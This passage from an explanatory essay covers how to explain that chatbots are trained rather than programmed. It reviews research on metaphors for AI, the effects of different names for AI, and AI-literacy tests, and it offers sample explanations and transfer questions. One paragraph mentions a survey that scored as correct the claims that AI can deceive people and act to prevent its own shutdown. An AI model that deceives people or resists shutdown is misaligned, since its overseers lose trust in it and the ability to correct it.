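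Editing out humanlike wording can also introduce mistakes. In the humanlike version of one article, language models use deep learning to "understand how characters, words, and sentences function together". In the plain version, deep learning "allows developers to understand" this. The edit no longer suggests that the model has a mind, but it implies that developers know how the model handles language, which contradicts the second of the three claims (that nobody can simply read off why the system behaves as it does).

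### The metaphors people choose for themselves

People already have metaphors for AI before anyone explains it to them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked almost 13,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. They surveyed about 1,000 people a month in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, and the sample matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education.

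After removing unusable answers, including some that appeared to be written by ChatGPT, the researchers had about 11,800 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups into 20 types. The most common were a tool (10 per cent), a brain (10), a search engine (9), an assistant (8) and a robot (8). Another 4 per cent compared AI to a child, 2 per cent to an animal such as a dog in training, and 2 per cent to a living thing such as a plant. Many of the analogies that explainers use have therefore already occurred to some listeners.

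Search engine and library metaphors together made up 14 per cent, which fits the common belief that chatbots look up stored answers. But a metaphor is weaker evidence of a belief than an answer to a direct question. Cheng and colleagues told participants they were interested in how people were thinking, not in accuracy. Someone who writes "search engine" may also mean only that they use a chatbot to find things out.

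The researchers measured how humanlike each metaphor was by using a language model to compare the probability of "he" or "she" with that of "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as humanlike because "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher". They also scored each metaphor for warmth and competence by comparing it with lists of words that suggest those qualities. Over the period, humanlike metaphors increased by 34 per cent and the warmth score by 41 per cent, while the competence score fell by 8 per cent. Metaphors of AI as a teacher, friend or assistant became more common, while those of AI as a computer or search engine became less common.

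The metaphors people used were also linked to how much they trusted AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and the date of the survey together explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. The type of metaphor explained another 3 per cent, and the scores for humanlikeness, warmth and competence another 6 per cent. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less.

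This doesn't show that metaphors cause trust. Trust could instead affect which metaphors people choose. An illustrator who believes AI companies stole her work will call AI a thief because she already distrusts it. A third factor could also affect both. Someone who gets a run of useful answers from a chatbot may start to trust it and compare it to an assistant.

The scores also overlap with what they are supposed to predict. One participant compared AI to a wise old friend who gives "very helpful advice". A high warmth score for that sentence partly reflects the person's good opinion of AI, so we would expect it to correlate with trust.

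A simple link between humanlike metaphors and trust in AI is less likely because the pattern differs between groups. Older people used more of these metaphors than younger people and trusted AI more, but women and non-binary people used more of them than men and trusted AI less.

Cheng and colleagues accept that their data can't show cause and effect, because they surveyed each person only once. Yet they advise designers to choose metaphors that produce an appropriate level of trust, which assumes that metaphors affect trust.

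### One system under several names

A system's name can affect people's attitudes when they know little else about it. In *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) asked 397 people, most of them in the UK, to rate one of ten terms without any description of the system. On a scale from 1 to 5, "artificial intelligence" scored 2.39 for humanlike qualities such as having intentions, and "computer program" scored 1.76. Participants also rated "computer program" as more controllable by humans than "artificial intelligence" (3.91 against 3.52).

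The result on control is the most relevant to the difference between designed and learned systems. Someone who hears "computer program" may expect that a programmer can easily change what it does. But Langer and colleagues did not ask where people thought a system's behaviour came from. The choice of term also had no clear effect on whether participants thought the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as forecasting the weather or diagnosing mental illness.

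In a second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system tells him which machine part to check. In the other, it evaluates his performance from recordings of his customer calls. Within each version, only the name of the decision-maker changed. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 for four of the six names, and for a human manager.

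| Name in the story | Evaluates Chris's calls | Assigns Chris a task |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Human manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |

Of the six names, "sophisticated statistical model" produced the most trust when the system evaluated calls and the least when it assigned tasks, so the most trusted name depended on the job. The job also affected trust more than the name did. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was almost 2.5 points higher when it assigned a task than when it evaluated calls, while the largest gap between two names for the same job was about 1.2 points.

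These results may differ from those of Hou and colleagues because the participants had very different amounts of information. Hou's participants read several pages about how the systems work, while Langer's had a name and at most a short story. Langer and colleagues suggest that a fuller description might weaken the effect of the name. If so, wording would matter more in a headline than in a long article, though neither team tested headlines.

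The names also don't mean quite the same thing. A robot and a statistical model are different kinds of machine, so people who pictured them differently were not necessarily mistaken.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Cheng and colleagues justify their interest in metaphors by citing well-known experiments by the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, who gave people a short report about rising crime in an invented city. Some people read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and others read that it was a virus infecting it. Those who read about a beast were more likely to want tougher law enforcement, while those who read about a virus leaned more towards social reform.

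Gerard Steen and colleagues failed to reproduce this result in 2014. They added a version with no metaphor, tried texts without the other metaphors that might have reinforced the main one, and in two of their four experiments asked people for their views before they read the report. They found no difference in effect between the beast and virus metaphors, and reading about crime made people favour enforcement more whichever version they saw.

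In a 2015 reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first experiments, and argued that researchers need up-to-date measures of it. They ran new experiments and again found that the metaphor had an effect.

The dispute leaves open how often a single metaphor changes opinions. Because the effect depends so much on how researchers measure it and on the state of public opinion, it is a weak basis for predicting how "grown" will affect opinions about AI. In both Steen's study and that of Hou and colleagues, people responded more to what a text was about than to how it was worded.

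Both sides measured which policies people preferred, not whether comparing crime to a virus helped readers understand why crime rises. An analogy could affect comprehension, as the plumbing analogy did for medical students, without changing anyone's opinion.

### Should teachers stop saying that AI "learns"?

The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a charity that promotes computing education, advises teachers not to say that AI "learns" or "understands" as a person does. In *The Language Labyrinth*, Rehak (2021) also objects to the uncritical use of "training" and "deciding". He worries that officials who believe AI can understand a case will let AI decide who gets social benefits or judge cases in court.

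Bender and Inie trace the complaint to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 about researchers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". Researchers who do this assume what they still have to prove, and McDermott thought the name was most likely to mislead the researchers themselves.

Experiments so far lend only limited support to these arguments about meaning. Hou and colleagues found little sign that humanlike wording quickly changes adults' opinions of AI. But teachers aim to give children a correct mental model, and children may be more easily misled than adults. In the Finnish study of pupils aged 12 and 13, the most common misconception was that AI is a humanlike machine.

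However, "learn" and "train" are the field's own terms. The National Education Policy Center notes that many of the most common terms in AI, including "machine learning" and "neural networks", compare computers with minds or brains. Pupils will meet these words whatever their teachers do. "Learned" is also a short way to say that nobody programmed the behaviour, and news reports use it that way.

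"Understands" is much less useful in an explanation. Pupils learn nothing from it about where the behaviour came from, so a teacher loses little by dropping it.

Replacing "learns" is harder, as the plain articles in Hou and colleagues' experiment show. The researchers avoided saying that models learn but kept "training". One article introduces language models as programs "designed to process and generate text", and only later mentions that part of the process does not involve explicit programming. For a reader who stopped after the first paragraph, this wording would have corrected the mistaken belief that the machine has a mind, but it could easily have encouraged the mistaken belief that people designed the system's behavior directly.

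A teacher can often avoid both problems by following Bender and Inie's advice to describe people as the ones acting, as in "The developers trained the model on millions of web pages." This sentence mentions training without suggesting that the model studied, though the teacher still needs to explain what training is once.

### A trial of "grown, not built"

None of these experiments compared "grown" with "programmed" or tested whether readers could apply what they had read to a new case. A trial that did both would need five groups, each reading a short text about the same chatbot, with only a sentence or two differing between groups.

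| Group | How the text says the chatbot got its behaviour | Sentence about what people chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers programmed it | No |
| 2 | It was grown, not built | No |
| 3 | A computer adjusted its numbers, using examples, until it did well | No |
| 4 | It was grown, not built | Yes |
| 5 | A computer adjusted its numbers, using examples, until it did well | Yes |

The added sentence would state that the developers chose the examples, the scoring and the use. Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show whether the slogan works better than a plain description. Groups 4 and 5 would show whether one extra sentence makes up for what the slogan leaves out. The first group's text is misleading, so the researchers would have to correct it at the end.

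The main outcome would be the answers to transfer questions, which ask about cases the text did not mention, with at least one question for each of the three claims. The markers should not know which text a person had read, and they should also count specific mistakes, such as believing that the chatbot is alive or that nobody is responsible for what it does. Questions about trust and regulation should come last and be analysed separately, so that a persuasive text is not mistaken for a clear one.

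The test should take place about four weeks after the reading. Campaigners value "grown, not built" because people can remember and repeat it, and an immediate test would not measure that advantage. A random half of the participants could also take a test straight after reading, but the other half should not, because answering questions is practice and could improve their later results. At four weeks, everyone could also explain in their own words how the chatbot came to behave as it does. This would show how often "grown" turns into "no one understands it at all", as it did in Twyman's essay.

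Suppose 40 per cent of one group answer a question correctly, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 50 per cent in another. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The number of people needed in each group is then:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

If 30 per cent of the participants do not return after four weeks, each group has to start with about 550 people, for a total of 2,750. That is about three times as many as Hou and colleagues recruited, but each person would read a paragraph instead of seven or eight pages.

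If group 2 did better than group 1 but no better than group 3, the slogan would be better than "programmed" but no better than plain words. If group 2 did better than group 3 on the first claim but worse on the third, and groups 4 and 5 did equally well on the third, explainers could keep the slogan as long as they added the sentence about human choice. The results would apply most directly to adults reading alone, and less directly to settings such as a briefing, where a politician can ask what "grown" means.

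## How can an explainer build an explanation and check that it worked?

A teacher or reporter who has to explain chatbots next week can write an explanation that starts from a mistake listeners are likely to make, then ask a few of them questions that would reveal whether they still make it. They can do this even though they don't have time to wait for a trial with 2,750 readers.

One attempt at such an explanation is *January AI Reality Check* (2026), a short note from SMACNA, a US association of sheet-metal and air-conditioning contractors. It opens with the common belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, then says that the chatbot creates a new response each time. It adds, correctly, that a chatbot doesn't learn from its users' questions.

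The note then goes wrong by twice comparing the chatbot with the human mind. It ends by saying that a detailed prompt gives the system more to match against its "memory", which makes it sound like a database again. Its claim that models don't store information as full sentences is mostly right, but Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that models sometimes reproduce training text word for word. The note also never mentions that people chose the training material.

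### An explanation in about 150 words

The version below is a new construction, and nobody has tested it on listeners.

> A payroll program deducts 20 per cent tax because a programmer typed in that rate, but a chatbot can write a wedding speech without a programmer having typed in rules for writing one. Instead, a computer adjusted billions of numbers in the chatbot's main part, a little at a time, until it became good at predicting the next word in a vast amount of text. It writes a speech by predicting one word after another, not by looking up answers in a database as many people think, so it can include a quotation that nobody ever said. Nobody chose those numbers one by one, so even the chatbot's makers can't simply look up why it wrote a particular line. But people did choose the text, what the chatbot is for, and which practice answers scored well. Many chatbots also use search tools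 that programmers wrote, which this explanation leaves out.

| Sentence | Its job | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| "You may think…" | Names the listener's likely belief | Survey: the database was the most popular answer in the poll that Mishra analysed |
| "A payroll program…" | Gives one written rule | Common knowledge about software |
| "A chatbot can write…" | Sets a trained case beside the rule | Technical fact; experiments with psychology students support contrasting cases |
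| "Instead, a computer…" | Says where the behaviour came from | Published code, such as Karpathy's, that anyone can run |
| "It now writes…" | Replaces the database with another process and gives a consequence | Technical fact; including a consequence is a judgement |
| "Nobody chose…" | Says what nobody wrote, and what follows | Developers' research on their own models |
| "But people did choose…" | Restores the human decisions | Developers' accounts, such as OpenAI's report on the goblins |
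| "This leaves out…" | States one limit | Descriptions of chatbot products |

The sentence about the makers leaves out a step, because nobody chose the numbers in the two-word spam filter either, yet anyone can read them. A teacher who has another minute should explain why billions of numbers are harder to read than two.

The closest experiment, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested videos rather than a paragraph. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One video presented language models as machines, one as tools and one as companions. All three explained that models learn from data, and the machине video also explained how they produce text.

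People who saw the companions video credited language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. The machines video didn't change those beliefs, but in a follow-up with 604 people it made viewers less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. So a short account of the mechanism can make people more careful without removing the idea that the model has a humanlike mind. The 150-word explanation doesn't address that idea directly, but it needs to when the audience is children.

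### Changing the words for other listeners

A ten-year-old may never have heard of a payroll or a database:

> A lift goes to floor 3 because somebody wrote a rule that button 3 means floor 3. Nobody wrote rules like that for what a chatbot says, and it doesn't keep a big list of answers. Its makers picked lots of writing, and a computer used it to play a game of guessing the next word. After each guess, the computer changed some numbers a tiny bit to make the guesses better. Now the chatbot makes its answers one word at a time, and some answers are wrong. Even its makers can't easily tell why. It sounds like a person because people wrote the words it practised on.

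The last sentence addresses the most common misconception among the Finnish pupils, that AI is humanlike. It gives children another explanation for the chatbot's human tone, which helps them more than just being told that the chatbot isn't human. This version leaves out the search tool, so a teacher should be ready to mention it if a child asks. An activity should follow, since the children in the gesture study improved only when they both trained a system and tested it.

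For a news reader, a reporter with one sentence to spare could write:

> Nobody programmed that answer: the company trained the chatbot on text it chose, and even its engineers can't simply look up the reason.

This fits all three claims into 23 words, but readers need some idea of what "trained" means, and it doesn't address the database. Before using it, a reporter should check that the answer didn't come from a web search.

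A legislator has to repeat the point to colleagues, who may pass on only one sentence of it:

> A chatbot's makers chose examples and a way of scoring, and a computer adjusted the chatbot until it scored well. Nobody typed in what it says, so when it says something harmful, there may be no single line to delete, and its makers have to investigate and test.

The sentences are short because ControlAI advises making an argument easy to repeat. One sentence mentions both the makers and the training, so a colleague who quotes it can't easily leave out the makers. The legislator also needs a reply for anyone who asks whether these systems are a complete mystery: "No. Researchers can trace how a model does some small tasks, but not most of what it does." Without that reply, the point could turn into "no one understands AI", as it did in Twyman's essay.

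### Why "Do you understand?" is a poor test

Asking listeners whether they understood is the simplest check, but it reveals little about what they know. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, asked respondents to rate their knowledge of AI and then tested them on 16 questions about what AI can already do. On the test, 24 per cent scored high, 61 per cent scored in the middle and 15 per cent scored low.

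Most high scorers claimed only a basic understanding (45 per cent) or a working knowledge (35 per cent). Among low scorers, 35 per cent claimed a basic understanding, 24 per cent a working knowledge and 13 per cent none. The other 28 per cent called their knowledge advanced or expert, or weren't sure, and the published results don't separate these answers. The groups also used AI with similar frequency, although low scorers were more likely never to have tried it.

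The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for safeguards on advanced AI, sponsored the survey and published it in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The correct answers on its test included that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who doubts those claims loses points and probably worries less about AI, so the finding that high scorers want stricter regulation may partly reflect the choice of questions. The test covers what AI can do, not how it is made, so a person could get full marks while believing that a programmer wrote the code that makes AI deceive people.

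Academic researchers have less of a stake in policy, and their comparisons also find a weak link between people's ratings of their own AI literacy and their test scores. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three such studies with 2,765 participants. The overall correlation was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the margin of error included zero. The estimate is rough because all three studies came from one research programme and the figures reported in the largest study are not quite consistent with each other.

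*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found correlations of 0.07 to 0.24 between self-rated and tested AI literacy among 288 Taiwanese teachers. One group of 43 teachers rated themselves highly but scored lower, while another 59 rated themselves low and scored close to average. Overestimation appeared as a distinct pattern only among teachers who had already had some AI-literacy education. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the teachers once, so they can't say whether that education caused the overestimation, but an explainer should take the possibility seriously, because a fluent talk could easily raise confidence more than knowledge.

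### What an objective test measures

Objective tests mark answers right or wrong instead of asking people to rate themselves. One of the better-studied examples is the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test, which Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues developed for university students (*GLAT*, 2024). It has 20 multiple-choice questions on understanding generative AI, using it, evaluating its output and ethics. Jin and colleagues began with 25 questions and dropped five that didn't distinguish well between strong and weak students.

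In a sample of 355 students, GLAT's internal consistency (how strongly answers to different questions correlate) was 0.80, above the 0.7 minimum that test designers usually want. Jin and colleagues then asked 83 students with healthcare backgrounds to interpret charts with a chatbot's help. After allowing for chart-reading skill and earlier performance, a student who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did about 0.22 of a standard deviation better on the task. Students' ratings of their own ChatGPT skill did not predict their results. GLAT's advantage over these self-ratings is modest, and chart-reading skill predicted performance better than either.

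The most important question for explaining learned systems is how a language model generates text. The wrong options include summarising web content and filling in templates. In a pilot study with 200 students, 27 per cent answered correctly, barely more than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while 90 per cent knew that generative AI is good at producing humanlike text. A student can therefore get a high total score without knowing how a model generates text.

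Anyone who uses the total should also allow for guessing, as *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) does. When each question has four options, the usual correction subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer. A person who guesses on all 20 questions will get about 5 right and 15 wrong, for a corrected score of about 0.

Some GLAT questions may test vocabulary more than understanding. Zhang and colleagues single out those on tokens and on retrieval-augmented generation (giving a model documents to draw on). GLAT is also in English, and its developers tried it only on students in higher education. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) introduced AICOS, a test that can be used with other adults. Verí reports that AICOS has 51 questions, and that the midpoint score on its 12-question short form is 8 among German-speaking adults. Verí also lists a 25-question test for grades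 7 to 9, but it is meant for children older than the ten-year-old.

### Four transfer questions

These tests suit courses better than a single paragraph or talk, where asking a few transfer questions is quicker. Each question below is about a chatbot with no search tool, because the database answer might be correct for a chatbot that has one.

- Battle: "The chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle. What would its makers have to change?"
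- Poem: "Someone asks for a poem about a dentist who is afraid of penguins. Nobody has ever written one. What will happen?"
- Excuse: "The chatbot recommends a restaurant that closed years ago. When the user asks why, it replies that it confused two streets. How much does that reply reveal about the cause?"
- Refund: "A shop's chatbot starts telling customers, wrongly, that they can't have refunds. Whose decisions could have led to this?"

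The answers for the four mistaken beliefs are predictions from the beliefs themselves, not replies that anyone has collected.

| What the listener pictures | Battle | Poem | Excuse | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | One line of code | It will fail unless a programmer planned for such poems | A lot, if it reports which rule it followed | The programmer who wrote the refund rule |
| Stored answers | One entry in the database | It will find nothing, or return the nearest match | A lot, because it can check which entry it fetched | Whoever entered the refund policy |
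| A hidden human | The worker's notes | The worker will write one, given time | As much as the worker will admit | The worker who typed the replies |
| A humanlike mind | Nothing: tell it the right date and it will remember | It will imagine the scene and describe it | A lot, unless it is lying | The chatbot's own |
| Sound answer | Retraining, added instructions or a search tool, with no guaranteed single fix | It will probably produce a new poem by predicting words | Little, because the reply is more predicted text | Those of the people who chose the examples, scoring, instructions and use |

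The sound answer about the battle is vague because no way of correcting the model is fully reliable. Lin explains that further training changes the same weights that hold the model's other knowledge and skills, so correcting one answer can make others wrong. Added instructions and search tools don't change the weights, but neither works every time.

An explainer should ask listeners for their reasons, because a short answer can be ambiguous. Someone who says "tell it the right date" may picture a mind that remembers, or may know that a model can use a correction for the rest of the same conversation. The explainer can find out which by asking, "Would a different user get the right date tomorrow?" The correct answer is that the correction won't help a different user, even if the product saves notes about the first one.

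No single question reveals every mistake. For example, people who imagine that the chatbot has a humanlike mind will correctly predict that it can produce the penguin poem, so only the other questions are likely to reveal their mistake. With a small audience, it is enough to ask two of the questions before the explanation and the other two after it. One pair may be harder than the other, so it helps to swap the pairs for half the listeners.

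Wrong answers also show which sentence to fix. If listeners expect the poem to fail, the sentences about adjusting numbers and predicting words need more time or an example. If they trust the chatbot's excuse, the explainer should add to the sentence about the makers that the chatbot can't reliably report its own reasons either. If they blame the shop's chatbot alone, the sentence about human choices came too late or went by too fast. For the legislator's version, the explainer should question the colleague who heard it second-hand.
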